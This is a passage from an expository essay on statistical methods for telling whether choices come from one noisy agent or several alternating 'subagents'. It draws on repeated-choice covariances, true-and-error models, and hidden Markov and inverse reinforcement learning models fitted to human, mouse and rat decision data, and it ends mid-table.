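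The researchers fitted the model to an earlier experiment on choices between sooner and later rewards, where it outperformed logit and three other standard models. But they note that when the weights are equal, the model is identical to a trembling-hand model of a single agent. A diner with one taste who picks at random on 60% of days would have the same choice frequencies as the diner in the example. An analyst who identifies the 60% exactly still can't tell whether it comes from a second self or from error.

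### What response times add

People usually decide faster when one option seems much better than the other, so response times can be evidence of how strong a preference is. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use this regularity to address a problem that arises even in a single choice between two options.

The canteen's original diner takes the spicy meal 60% of the time. Whether he values it more on average depends on the shape of the noise. The spicy meal might seem better by 1 on 60% of days, and the mild meal better by 2 on the other 40%, in which case he would value the mild meal more by an average of 0.2. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that without assumptions about noise, we can't infer anything about preferences from choice frequencies.

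In this example, though, the diner would decide faster on the days when he takes the mild meal, because the difference seems larger. Let *p* be the probability of the spicy meal, and let *F*<sub>spicy</sub>(*t*) and *F*<sub>mild</sub>(*t*) be the shares of spicy and mild choices that he makes within time *t*. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the diner values the spicy meal at least as much on average if, for every *t*,

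$$F_{\text{mild}}(t) \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,F_{\text{spicy}}(t)$$

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *p* shows why. The condition becomes that, for every time *t*, the mild meal is chosen within *t* no more often than the spicy meal. Since fast choices reflect large differences, large differences in favour of the mild meal are never more common than equally large ones in favour of the spicy meal, so the average difference cannot favour the mild meal. In the example, the fastest choices are all of the mild meal, so the condition fails and the analyst draws no conclusion.

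The two diners at the start of this section have the same choice frequencies on menus of two, but an analyst can also tell them apart by their response times. Subagents with strong tastes would choose quickly, while the indifferent diner would take longer because he sees no difference between the meals. The analyst would need to know roughly how fast each diner generally chooses, for example from choices between a good meal and a spoiled one.

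The condition also tests for ordinary noise. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that it holds for the more popular option whenever the noise is symmetric, as in logit choice, and also in standard psychological models where a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold. If the condition fails for a diner who takes the spicy meal 60% of the time, these single-agent models are wrong. Two subagents could explain the failure if the one who decides less often has the stronger taste. A single agent who makes rare but large errors could explain it just as well, because response times depend on how much better one meal seems to the diner, and a large error makes him decide as quickly as a strong taste does.

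## Asking the same chooser the same question again

Suppose the canteen's diner chooses between the spicy and the mild meal twice a day, first when he orders in the morning and again at the counter. Each time, he picks the spicy meal 60% of the time. If he has one taste and makes independent errors, his morning answer does not help predict his answer at the counter. If one of two subagents is in charge for the whole day, the morning answer helps a great deal, because the same subagent gives both answers. The two answers then agree more often than they would if each were an independent choice with a 60% chance of spicy.

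### The covariance identity

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* defines this precisely for annotators who each judge the same pair of options twice. One answer counts as +1 and the other as −1, and *m* is the average answer an annotator would give if asked many times. Someone who gives the +1 answer 80% of the time has an *m* of 0.6. The variance of *m* across annotators is the persistent disagreement between them.

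Call the two answers *Y*<sub>1</sub> and *Y*<sub>2</sub>. The paper assumes that, for any one annotator, the second answer does not depend on the first. Their product then averages *m*<sup>2</sup> for that annotator, and E[*m*<sup>2</sup>] over all annotators. Either answer alone averages E[*m*]. The covariance is the average product minus the product of the averages, so

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1, Y_2) = E[m^2] - (E[m])^2 = \mathrm{Var}(m)$$

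An even split between the two answers can come from at least three populations.

| Population | *m* | Covariance | Annotators who change their answer | Annotators who abstain if they can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers, as if flipping a coin | 0 | 0 | 50% | None |
| Two equal camps with firm opposite views | +1 or −1 | 1 | None | None |
| Nobody has a preference, but the form demands one | 0 | 0 | 50% | All |

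Repeating the question identifies the camps with firm views, but it cannot distinguish people who waver from people who have no preference. Letting annotators abstain separates those last two groups but does not identify the firm camps. The paper proves that an analyst needs both kinds of data to determine how much of the disagreement is persistent and how many people have no preference. It assumes that people without a preference are equally likely to pick either answer when they have to choose. If they always picked the left-hand option instead, they would seem to have firm views unless the experimenter swapped the positions.

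The paper also proves that the covariance is always twice the gap between how often two people picked at random disagree and how often one person asked twice gives different answers. Suppose 62.5% of diners prefer the spicy meal, the rest prefer the mild one, and everyone takes the wrong tray one day in ten. The spicy meal's share is then 60%. Two diners picked at random disagree 48% of the time, while a single diner asked twice gives different answers 18% of the time. The gap is 30 percentage points, so the covariance is 0.6.

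All the paper's experiments use simulated data. In the main one, the questions had the same overall answer frequencies but differed in whether disagreement came from noise, lasting differences or a lack of preference. A rule that used only anonymous answers did little better than guessing, and only the combination of repeats and abstentions reliably identified all three cases. Since the researchers generated the data from their own assumptions, the results confirm the algebra but do not show how real annotators behave.

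*Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) gives counts for 327 people who each made ten choices between gambles twice. On the first of these choices, 181 people took the safer gamble both times, 75 took the riskier one both times, and 71 switched. The covariance between the first and second answers is 0.46, about half the total variance. Roughly half the variation on this question therefore came from lasting differences between people, if nobody repeated their first answer from memory.

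A lasting difference in choices doesn't have to come from a difference in goals. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* points out that annotators may have understood the task differently and each stuck to their own interpretation.

### One diner in place of many annotators

The same algebra applies to a single diner if days replace annotators, although the paper does not make this substitution. If *m* is the diner's average answer on a given day, the covariance between his morning and counter answers equals the variance of *m* from day to day.

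*True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable* (Birnbaum, 2013) gives invented counts that match the canteen's two explanations. Each record below covers 100 days with two answers a day, and 60% of all answers are spicy.

| | Spicy twice | One of each | Mild twice | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One taste for spicy food, with errors 40% of the time | 36 | 48 | 16 | 0 |
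| Spicy taste on 63% of days, mild on the rest, with errors 11% of the time | 50 | 20 | 30 | 0.56 |

The tally easily separates these explanations when the meals come in pairs, which it could not do with a single long column of meals, but it needs enough pairs. When the true covariance is zero, the standard error of its estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of pairs, or about 0.2 with 20 pairs and 0.1 with 100.

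Both answers in a pair must fall within one subagent's spell of control. Suppose that between the two questions there is a probability *r* that the coalition draws lots again for who is in charge. The second answer then comes from the same subagent with probability 1 − *r*, and otherwise from a fresh draw that has nothing to do with the first. The covariance becomes

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1, Y_2) = (1-r)\,\mathrm{Var}(m)$$

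where *m* now varies between subagents. If two error-free subagents share control 60 to 40, Var(*m*) is 0.96. The covariance is 0.72 if they redraw a quarter of the time and zero if they redraw before every choice, which makes them look exactly like noise on this question. A covariance of zero therefore rules out subagents who stay in charge for a while, but not subagents who take turns at random from one choice to the next.

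A positive covariance shows that something lasted from the first answer to the second, but not necessarily a goal. A diner with a blocked nose may misjudge the mild meal all day and take the spicy one twice by mistake. A negative covariance would mean that the assumptions are wrong, because under them the covariance equals a variance, which cannot be negative. This could easily happen if the diner likes variety and avoids repeating himself, as some of the people in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment may have done.

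### True preferences and errors

In *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, Birnbaum and Bahra (2012) modeled one person's repeated answers to examine the rule of stochastic dominance. One gamble dominates another if, for every sum, it offers at least as good a chance of winning that much or more, and for some sum a better chance. One of their questions offers a choice between two urns, each holding 100 tickets.

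| | Urn G | Urn F |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 90 for $96, 5 for $14, 5 for $12 | 85 for $96, 5 for $90, 10 for $12 |
| Chance of $96 or more | 90% | 85% |
| Chance of $90 or more | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of $14 or more | 95% | 90% |
| Chance of $12 or more | 100% | 100% |

Urn G is never worse, but urn F can look attractive because two of its three prizes are large. A second question, with urns G′ and F′, has the same structure but shows the dominated urn first. Each person answers both questions in every block, a long series of choices mostly about other gambles.

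The model assumes that in any one block the person either truly prefers the dominated urn in both questions, with probability *p*, or truly prefers the better urn in both. On each question the person then answers against that preference with probability *e*, which is below one half, and the errors are independent. The probabilities of the possible pairs of answers are

$$P(FF') = p(1-e)^2 + (1-p)e^2$$

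$$P(GG') = pe^2 + (1-p)(1-e)^2$$

$$P(FG') = P(GF') = e(1-e)$$

A person picks the dominated urn twice by making no errors if they truly prefer it, or by making two errors if they truly prefer the better urn. A mixed pair requires exactly one error under either preference, so the share of mixed pairs is 2*e*(1 − *e*), which gives the error rate without any assumption about *p*. The share of double violations then gives *p*.

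This model is a two-state case of the covariance identity. The average answer in a block is either 1 − 2*e* or its negative, so the covariance is 4*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 2*e*)<sup>2</sup>. The covariance is zero if the person has the same true preference in every block, whether or not that preference obeys the rule.

Birnbaum and Bahra illustrate the calculation with four invented people who each complete 20 blocks.

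| | Blocks with two violations | With one | With none | Share of answers that violate dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane | 2 | 9 | 9 | 33% |
| Joe | 4 | 4 | 12 | 30% |
| Jill | 13 | 6 | 1 | 80% |
| Jake | 2 | 16 | 2 | 50% |

Jane gave mixed answers in 9 of 20 blocks. Setting 2*e*(1 − *e*) equal to 0.45 gives an error rate of 0.34. If she always truly preferred the better urn, we would expect her to err twice in 0.34<sup>2</sup>, or about 12%, of the blocks. That is 2.3 blocks out of 20, and she erred twice in 2. Errors alone can therefore explain her violations, and the covariance between her answers is −0.02.

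Joe violated the rule slightly less often, but he gave mixed answers in only 4 blocks, so his error rate is 0.11. Errors alone would produce two violations in about 1.3% of blocks, or about 0.25 blocks in 20, and he had 4 such blocks. Under the model, he truly preferred the dominated urn in an estimated 24% of blocks. The covariance is 0.44. Birnbaum and Bahra calculate a probability below 0.001 that errors alone would produce 4 or more blocks with two violations, but their calculation treats the estimated error rate as exact. A direct test of whether his two answers are independent gives a probability of 0.037, a more cautious measure of the evidence from 20 blocks.

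Jill's answers fit a steady preference for the dominated urn with some errors, but Jake's do not fit the model. Under the model, mixed pairs should make up less than half the total, and the two kinds should be equally common. Jake had 16 mixed pairs, and in 14 of them he chose G and then F′. Someone who always pressed the button for the first urn would produce this pattern, because the second question reverses the order of the urns.

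### The students' answers

Birnbaum and Bahra gave these questions to 102 psychology students, who each attended two 90-minute sessions a week apart. Ten students, picked at random, played one of their chosen gambles for real money. Each block contained well over 100 choices, and most students completed at least ten blocks.

The median student violated dominance in 69% of answers, and only two students never did. Under the model, 86 of the 102 students truly violated dominance in at least some blocks, and 39 did so in all of them. The median estimates were 0.88 for the share of blocks with a true violation and 0.17 for the error rate. Most of the violations were therefore not momentary errors.

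In this model, a "true" preference is only one that lasts for a block, so a misreading that recurs every time counts as one. Many of these students would probably call their choice a mistake if someone showed them the chances of winning each amount. The error rate also includes random choices by students who had no preference, since they could not abstain. Repeating a question separates lasting causes from fleeting ones, but deciding which lasting causes are goals takes a further assumption, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies.

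There was also some evidence that individual students changed state. Among the students whom the model placed between always and never violating the rule, 34 had more double violations than independent answers would produce, and 12 had fewer. If answers were independent, we would expect an even split, and one this uneven is unlikely to be chance.

The model fitted badly in seven cases. One student violated dominance in 20 of 21 blocks on one question and in only 3 on the other. Birnbaum and Bahra suggest that a few people noticed that the better urn has more visible advantages in the second question. If so, the two questions were not equivalent for them, and their mixed answers did not measure error. Repeating the identical question would avoid this problem but make the first answer easier to remember.

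### Whether choice proportions are enough

Psychologists have argued about whether they need to look at pairs and patterns of answers at all. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober asked 18 people to choose between gambles in order to find out whether their preferences were transitive, meaning that someone who prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* also prefers *a* to *c*. There were three sets of five gambles, and each pair within a set came up 20 times. The researchers modelled each choice as the best option under a preference ordering drawn at random, which is rotating control without errors. Write *P<sub>ab</sub>* for the proportion of times a person chooses *a* over *b*. If all the orderings are transitive, then for any three options

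$$P_{ab} + P_{bc} - P_{ac} \le 1$$

This generalizes the limit in Si's example, where 90% chose A over B and 90% chose B over C, so at least 80% had to prefer A to C. The choice proportions of all but one participant were compatible with these conditions.

Birnbaum (2011) objects that very different choosers can have the same choice proportions. In his example, two people each answer three questions in 100 blocks.

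| Answers in a block | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, *a* over *c* | 33 | 0 |
| *a* over *b*, *c* over *b*, *c* over *a* | 33 | 0 |
| *b* over *a*, *b* over *c*, *c* over *a* | 34 | 0 |
| *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, *c* over *a* | 0 | 66 |
| *b* over *a*, *c* over *b*, *a* over *c* | 0 | 34 |

Both choosers pick *a* over *b* about two thirds of the time, *b* over *c* about two thirds, and *a* over *c* about one third. The first is a coalition of three subagents, each with a coherent ordering, while the second makes cyclic choices in every block. The proportions satisfy the inequality in both cases.

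The blocks can show this only if one subagent usually stays in control for all three answers in a block. If the first person's subagents drew lots before every choice, the three answers could come from different subagents. The circle in the fourth row would then appear in about 30% of blocks (two thirds cubed), although no subagent has circular preferences.

In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), including Regenwetter, defend the use of proportions. They point out that the inequality does not require independent answers or stable probabilities, because proportions that satisfy it still do so when averaged. A person could change preferences many times and still satisfy it, as long as the preferences were transitive each time. This is a good reason to count proportions that clearly break the inequality as evidence against an error-free coalition with transitive orderings. It does not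 answer Birnbaum's example, where the proportions satisfy the inequality but the preferences are circular.

The statistical test of the inequality assumes that a person's repeated answers are independent and have a constant probability. Birnbaum found signs in the same data that this assumption is wrong. He compared every pair of repetitions of the questions for each participant. For 15 of the 18 participants, the answers were less alike the further apart the repetitions were.

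Cha and colleagues respond with a test that counts how often a person's answer to a question changes from one repetition to the next. It rejected independence in only about 3% of 540 cases, no more than chance would produce. But the test can easily miss a lasting preference when the answers are lopsided. If someone gives the same answer 18 times out of 20, we would expect 3.4 changes if the answers were independent, with a standard error of 1.7. If the two exceptions came together at the end, there would be only one change, which is still within two standard errors of 3.4.

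They also criticise two tests that Birnbaum devised. One measures how much the number of changed answers varies between pairs of repetitions, and the other checks whether that number grows with the time between them. In simulations with independent answers, tests that should have raised a false alarm 5% of the time did so 4.2% to 6.4% of the time. They add that no participant failed either test in all three sets of gambles, though the sets were mixed together and any real change should have affected them all.

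The second criticism is fair, but chance does not easily explain the number of failures. In Cha and colleagues' own calculations, one test gave 14 results below the 5% threshold and the other gave 15. With 18 participants and three sets, chance would produce about three per test, even at the highest false-alarm rate in the simulations. Some participants' answers were probably not independent, although the dependence was too weak to appear every time.

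Their most important objection is that the true-and-error model requires a "blocking" assumption that preferences can change between blocks but not within them. The researcher decides where the blocks begin and end, and the participant does not know. If preferences could change at any moment, the model would fit every possible record with no errors, and so would explain nothing. Birnbaum (2013) replies that the model can fail when each question appears twice in a block, as it does for Jake, because two parameters then have to account for three independent frequencies. But he and Bahra concede that people may really change their preferences from one choice to the next.

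The formula with *r* shows that changes of control within a block pull the covariance towards zero, and the model counts these changes as errors. A wrong blocking assumption of this kind can therefore hide subagents, but it can't make a single agent look like several. An analyst can take a clearly positive covariance seriously without knowing exactly when preferences change, but a covariance near zero is informative only if the blocks are short enough.

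Choice proportions can also mislead an analyst whose model has no errors. Suppose a person picks an obviously worse gamble 10% of the time. With enough data, the analyst must conclude that the person sometimes prefers it. Birnbaum (2011) notes that if the same person also changes their answer on 18% of repeats, the error rate is 10%, because 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and errors account for all the bad choices.

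### People who reversed every choice

The most striking evidence against independent answers comes from *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs* (Birnbaum and Bahra, 2012). Its three experiments had 136 students in total. Each set of five gambles gave ten pairs, and each pair appeared twice in a block with the positions swapped. Some students chose the same gamble both times for every pair in one block, but chose the other gamble on all 20 questions in another block. This happened with 10 of 51 students in the first experiment, 7 of 43 in the second and 1 of 42 in the third. In total, there were 410 pairs of opposite blocks.

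Independent answers would almost never produce a complete reversal. The probability that two independent answers to the same question differ is at most one half, so the probability that all 20 differ is at most about one in a million. If every student had completed 20 blocks with each of three sets of gambles, there would have been about 77,500 pairs of blocks, and we would expect fewer than 0.1 complete reversals among them.

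Such people were a minority. In the first experiment, students gave the same answer to a repeated question 86% of the time within a block and 80% of the time between blocks. This gap of 0.06 is half the average covariance, so the covariance was only about 0.12 and most of the inconsistency was fleeting.

Remembered answers could explain some of the agreement within blocks. In the first two experiments a block had only about 25 choices, and a student who recalled the first answer could repeat it. The 20 answers would then amount to ten independent ones, and a student with no preferences would reverse them all in one in 1,024 comparisons between two blocks. With up to 190 pairs of blocks for each set of gambles, complete reversals could happen fairly often. But random answers to ten pairs fit a preference ordering only 12% of the time. Participant 134, who reversed all 60 answers across the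 three sets, followed a single ordering without exception for six blocks in a row in each set. Memory within a block cannot produce that, because at least 98 other choices came between one block and the next with the same gambles.

The third experiment mixed all the gambles into blocks of 107 choices, partly to overload the students' memory. Agreement within blocks fell to 77%, only two points above agreement between blocks. We would expect this if memory had raised agreement in the earlier experiments, but longer blocks also give preferences more time to change. The repeats must be far enough apart for people to forget their first answer, yet close enough for the same subagent to be in charge. Cha and colleagues offer some evidence that memory was not the main cause in Regenwetter's data. Gambles for prizes such as film rentals and coffee should have been easier to remember than gambles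 for similar sums of money, but Birnbaum's tests failed no more often for the prize gambles than for the money gambles.

Learning could also cause people to change their answers. The students who faced the dominance questions violated the rule in 69% of answers in their first two blocks and 60% in their ninth and tenth, among those who got that far, and the rate did not fall further with more practice. Between their first and last blocks, 29 students improved, 25 got worse and 48 stayed the same, so learning to follow the rule can account for only a small part of the variation. Joe, the invented student with 24% true violations, might have been one of those who learned. Choices between a safer gamble and a riskier one have no correct answer to learn, but people may discover what they like by choosing, which Birnbaum (2011) suggests as one reason preferences change.

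Participant 134's record could reflect such a discovery or a change of mind. Each of the three sets of gambles traded off two of three features: the chance of the higher prize, its size, and the size of the lower prize. In the answers at the end of the first day, the chance mattered most, then the lower prize, then the higher prize. By the tenth block, on the second day, the lower prize mattered more than the chance. By the twelfth, the higher prize mattered most, then the lower prize, then the chance. Two subagents with opposite priorities would not produce the tenth-block ranking by taking turns, so a coalition would need a third member, whereas a single agent could have revised how much each feature mattered.

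The first ranking never returned in this record. A person who changes their mind once has one set of goals before the change and another after it, so an analyst can describe them as a single agent at each time. If subagents share control, the same orderings should keep recurring. Pairs of answers within blocks can't distinguish a single change of mind from shared control, because the covariance is the same whether the 63 spicy days in the canteen record come first or are scattered among the mild ones.

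## The order of choices in time

Pairs of answers can show that something lasted from one choice to the next. A full sequence can also show how long it lasted and whether it came back. Suppose a walker meets two forks on every walk, and reaches the second whichever way he turns at the first. Over many walks he turns left half the time at each fork. He may turn at random each time, or he may have one subagent that always turns left and another that always turns right, with one of them in charge of each whole walk.

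| Route | Random turns | One subagent per walk |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 25% | 50% |
| Left, right | 25% | 0% |
| Right, left | 25% | 0% |
| Right, right | 25% | 50% |

The tally at each fork is the same in both cases, but the routes are different. But a single agent could also produce the routes in the last column. He may have no preference at the first fork and then repeat his turn out of habit, or he may prefer the village on the left when he is cheerful and the woods on the right when he is not. If the analyst counts the first turn as part of the situation at the second fork, a single logit agent can match the coalition as closely as we like, as it can in any one environment.

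Longer walks can distinguish a walker who tends to repeat his last turn from one controlled by a single subagent for the whole walk. Suppose there are three forks, and each subagent turns against its usual direction one time in ten. Two successive turns then agree 82% of the time. A walker with no lasting preference who repeats his previous turn 82% of the time would show the same pattern at any two neighbouring forks. But after a wrong turn, the subagent usually goes back to its usual direction, while the walker who repeats himself tends to continue in the new one. Routes that change direction and change back make up 9% of walks with subagents and about 3% of walks by the repeating walker.

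A mood that lasts for the whole walk would also bring the walker back to his usual direction after a slip. So the analyst can't tell a mood from a subagent by persistence alone, and needs to know something about what persists.

### Hidden Markov models

Most records of choices do not show when control could have passed from one subagent to another. Researchers often handle this with a hidden Markov model, which assumes that the chooser is always in one of *K* states that the analyst cannot observe. Each state has its own rule for choosing. Between choices, the chooser stays in the same state or moves to another, with probabilities that depend only on the current state.

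Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, used such a model to study mice that turned a wheel to report whether a striped pattern was on the left or the right of a screen. In state *k*, the probability of a rightward choice is

$$P(\text{right} \mid x, k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w_k \cdot x}}$$

Here *x* consists of four influences on the choice: the contrast of the pattern (positive on the right, negative on the left), a constant, the mouse's previous choice, and the side of the previous pattern. The weights *w<sub>k</sub>* set how much each matters in state *k*. A mouse with a large weight on contrast follows the pattern, and one with a large weight on the constant favours one side whatever it sees.

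The analyst must estimate the weights for each state and the probabilities of moving between states and of starting a session in each one. The usual algorithm, expectation-maximisation, first uses the current estimates to calculate how likely the mouse was to be in each state at each choice, given all the choices before and after. It then re-estimates the weights and probabilities, counting each choice towards each state in proportion to that likelihood, and repeats both steps. If a mouse stays in a state with probability *a* from one choice to the next, its visits to that state last 1/(1 − *a*) choices on average, so a probability of 0.94 means about 17 choices and 0.98 means 50.

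A model with more states can always fit the data at least as well as one with fewer, because it has more numbers to adjust. Researchers therefore fit models with different numbers of states to part of the data and compare how well they predict the rest. A state that captures only chance patterns in the first part will make the predictions worse.

The number of states that gives the best predictions may still differ from the number the agent has. Suppose the walker's liking for the left path fades steadily over a year, and the analyst sets aside some walks from throughout the year for testing. A model with two states would divide the year into a left-turning period and a right-turning one. Adding a third state for the months in between would improve the predictions, and a fourth might improve them again, even though the walker never switched between states.

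*Limitations of a proposed correction for slow drifts in decision criterion* describes a single chooser of this kind. In its 2022 model, the chooser compares a noisy impression of each stimulus with a criterion, which is the sum of a fixed baseline, a slow drift, and the effects of the previous choice and its outcome. Such a chooser can produce long runs of similar choices without separate states.

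### Runs of errors in mice

Lapses are mistakes that animals make even when the right answer is easy to see. In rodents, they can affect 10–20% of trials. The classic model treats lapses as independent, as if the animal tossed a biased coin before each trial to decide whether to use the stimulus. This is a hidden Markov model with two states in which the next state does not depend on the current one. If the animal lapses 20% of the time, its visits to the lapse state last 1.25 trials on average.

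Ashwood and colleagues tested this model on 37 mice trained to make choices for water, each with at least 3,000 trials. They used the first 90 trials of each session, when the pattern was equally likely to appear on either side. A model with three states predicted the held-out choices better than the lapse model for every mouse, though the average gain in accuracy was only 2.8%. In one state, called "engaged", the mouse mostly followed the pattern. In the other two it favoured the left or the right. The median mouse stayed engaged for 24 trials at a time and biased for 12 or 13.

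One mouse chose correctly on 80% of trials overall, but on 90% when engaged and about 60% when biased. Its errors were not independent, since it made roughly two thirds of them in the biased states, which accounted for 31% of its trials. The mice changed state within 83% of the 2,017 sessions, so they were not simply using different strategies on different days.

The evidence for exactly three states is weaker. Predictions continued to improve slightly with four and five states, and the fourth mainly divided the engaged state into two versions with slightly different biases. Ashwood and colleagues kept three because the result was simpler and easier to interpret. In a second experiment, where mice judged the rate of a flashing light, they chose four. They also analysed 27 people who compared moving dots. For 24 of them, two or three states explained the choices better than the lapse model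 did. In the two-state version, people leaned towards a different answer in each state and switched states a median of six times per session.

To test for slow drift, the researchers fitted PsyTrack, a model whose weights change gradually from trial to trial. The three-state switching model predicted better for all 37 mice. On simulated data, the switching model did better when the simulated animal switched between states, and the two models did about equally well when its weights drifted. Drift alone would therefore be unlikely to make the switching model predict better for every mouse, although the mice may have drifted as well as switched.

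The states may not have different goals. It seems more likely that the mouse wants water in every state and sometimes pays less attention to the pattern. But an analyst could also describe the left-biased state as a subagent that likes turning the wheel to the left, because the formula for each state is the logit formula for two options, with *w<sub>k</sub>* · *x* as the difference in utility. Ashwood and colleagues call the states strategies and suggest exploration, incomplete learning and the brain's limited capacity to process information as possible reasons for them.

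### Lapses that respond to rewards

In *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021) changed the rewards to test whether lapses serve a purpose. Their rats judged whether a series of clicks, flashes or both was faster or slower than 12.5 per second. They chose the right port for fast and the left port for slow, and received 24 microlitres of water for a correct choice. The 17 rats lapsed on 21% of trials with clicks, 17% with flashes and 6% with both.

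Movement slips should be equally common whatever the stimulus, so they cannot explain these differences. Inattention could explain them if clicks and flashes together are harder to ignore. The researchers therefore added trials on which the clicks varied as usual but the flashes always came at 12 per second, so the flashes gave almost no information. These trials should attract as much attention as the other combined trials, but the rats lapsed more often on them.

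Pisupati and colleagues propose that the rats were exploring. A rat that is unsure how much reward each action brings may learn something useful by trying the one that currently seems worse. It should explore more when it is more uncertain, and clearer stimuli reduce its uncertainty because it can better tell which action earned the reward in which situation.

A change in the reward on one side separates this explanation from the others.

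| Cause of lapses | Expected effect of changing only the right-hand reward |
|---|---|
| Slips of movement | No change in lapses |
| Inattention | Lapses change for both fast and slow stimuli |
| Exploration | Lapses change for fast stimuli only |

The results matched the last row. With 36 microlitres on the right, three rats lapsed less often on the fastest stimuli and about as often as before on the slowest. With 16 microlitres, another three lapsed more often on the fastest stimuli, with no change on the slowest. In a test with five rats, the researchers rewarded half of the wrong leftward choices on fast trials, and lapses on those trials increased. On occasional trials where a light showed which port had water, the rats chose almost perfectly, however unequal the rewards were.

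If a lapse helps a rat learn which actions bring rewards, it serves the rat's goal and is not noise. The reward experiments give better evidence about goals than the runs of errors in mice, because the researchers varied something the animals wanted and saw which choices changed. The groups were small, though, and several subagents that all wanted water might respond in the same way.

Exploration could also produce runs of errors. The rats lapsed less often on fast stimuli after a rewarded choice on the right and more often after an unrewarded one, so each outcome influenced later choices. The biased periods in mice may therefore be long bouts of exploration. Researchers could test this by changing the reward on one side and comparing lapses within each hidden state. If the mice are exploring in the biased states, their lapses there should respond as the rats' did, whereas lapses on both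 sides should change if they are ignoring the pattern.

### What makes animals switch

More recent studies have looked for the causes of the switches. Mohammadi, Ashwood and Pillow (2025), in *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making*, allowed recent events to affect the probability of moving from state *i* to state *j*:

$$P(j \mid i, x) \propto e^{B_{ij} + v_j \cdot x}$$

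The number *B<sub>ij</sub>* is the baseline tendency to make that move. The list *x* mainly contains running averages of past choices, stimuli and rewards, weighted toward recent trials. The weights *v<sub>j</sub>* set how much each item in *x* affects the mouse's tendency to enter state *j*.

The researchers analysed 37 mice doing a modified wheel task. After the first 90 trials, the pattern appeared on one side 80% of the time for a block of 20 to 100 trials, and then on the other side just as often. They settled on four states, with one engaged and one biased state leaning to each side. The mice tended to use the states that leaned towards the side where the pattern usually appeared in that block. This kind of bias earns water, so it makes sense as a strategy for a single agent.

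Past choices and stimuli predicted switches between left-leaning and right-leaning states, while past rewards predicted switches between engaged and disengaged ones. Mice that had recently earned more water were more likely to disengage, perhaps because they were no longer thirsty. If so, their motivation changed, but a single agent that values each drink less than the last would do the same.

Arousal also predicts which state an animal is in. In *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements*, Hulsey, Zumwalt and colleagues (2024) trained 13 mice to classify sounds or images by licking to the left or right. Because they also counted trials with no response, they could identify a disengaged state, in which the mouse had stopped doing the task. The best model had three to five states, depending on the mouse. Mice were most likely to be in their best-performing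 state when their pupils were of medium size, which indicates moderate arousal. A classifier using pupil size and movement could distinguish this state from the disengaged state with 88% accuracy, and from the other poorer states with 78% accuracy. These are correlations, but they suggest that an animal can change state because it is drowsy or agitated, without any change in its goals.

In *Psychedelics shift decision strategies and reconfigure orbitofrontal dynamics*, Delgado-Sallent, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained 84 mice to watch flashes on both sides and choose the side with more flashes whenever they were ready. They described the choices using a model with three states, one engaged and two biased. Some of the mice then received psilocybin or ketamine. At moderate doses, both drugs made the mice slower and more accurate, and the mice spent more time in the engaged state.

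The same three states described the choices with and without the drugs. The drugged mice waited for more evidence in both the engaged and the biased states, so the drugs did more than change which state the mice were in. This looks like a general increase in caution, which does not require different goals.

Response times do not settle the question either. Strong tastes usually lead to fast choices, so fast responses in a biased state might suggest a subagent with a strong taste for one side. The mice in this experiment responded faster when biased, but in Ashwood and colleagues' experiment the slowest responses came from the biased states. Engaged mice in the flash task had a reason to wait, since more flashes gave them more information, and this could explain the difference without any difference in taste.

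Other states concern how much an animal wants a reward. In *Dorsal raphe nucleus controls motivation-state transitions in monkeys*, monkeys pursued or rejected each opportunity in a series, and often made the same decision many times in a row. A model with two motivation states reproduced these runs, while a model with one state did not. A shift in motivation is closer to a change in goals than a lapse of attention is, but a single agent whose appetite rises and falls could produce the same runs.

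### Inferring several reward functions

The hidden states described so far are rules for choosing. An analyst who wants to infer goals can instead give each state a reward function and derive the rule from it. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, assume that an animal has *K* reward functions, follows one at a time with logit noise, and switches between them with fixed probabilities. Their algorithm works as follows:

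1. The analyst chooses *K* and starts with a guess at each reward function and at the probabilities of starting with it and switching to it.
2. For each action, the algorithm calculates the probability that each reward function was in control, given the whole sequence of actions.
3. It uses these results to update the starting and switching probabilities.
4. For each reward function, it draws a sample of actions according to the probabilities from step 2. The log odds of the actions in each location give the differences in their long-run value. The algorithm subtracts the value of what each action leads to, and solves a set of linear equations for the rewards.
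5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the estimates settle.

Zhu and colleagues applied this to an earlier experiment in which mice spent seven hours exploring a dark labyrinth with 127 locations. One group of ten mice was short of water and another was not. The researchers chose *K* with the Bayesian information criterion, a score that improves with better fit and worsens with extra parameters. Two reward functions scored best for each group. In the thirsty group, one led the mice to the water and the other led them back to the entrance, so the researchers called them "thirsty" and "tired". They called the other group's reward functions "exploring" and "tired".

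Going for water and going home are different aims, so these states are better candidates for subagents than the biased states in the wheel task. But a single mouse can want both water and rest, and want water less after a drink. The port also released water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that always wanted water and remembered its last drink could sensibly leave and return later. If the model's rewards depend only on the mouse's location and action, they cannot represent this memory, and the departure looks like a change of goal.

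*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes some of this history in its model. The probability of a switch depends on the animal's location, and the rewards can depend on several recent locations. The model described two sets of animal data better than versions without history did. This shows that history matters, but the analyst still has to decide whether to include it in one agent's reward function or use it to explain switches between several agents.

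Another of Zhu and colleagues' experiments shows more clearly that separate reward functions need not mean separate goals. Nine mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water, and the experimenters swapped the spouts once a mouse was doing well. The information criterion supported either two or three reward functions, and the researchers chose three because that model was easier to interpret biologically.

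| State | Typical behaviour | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Repeats a rewarded choice and switches after an error | 86% |
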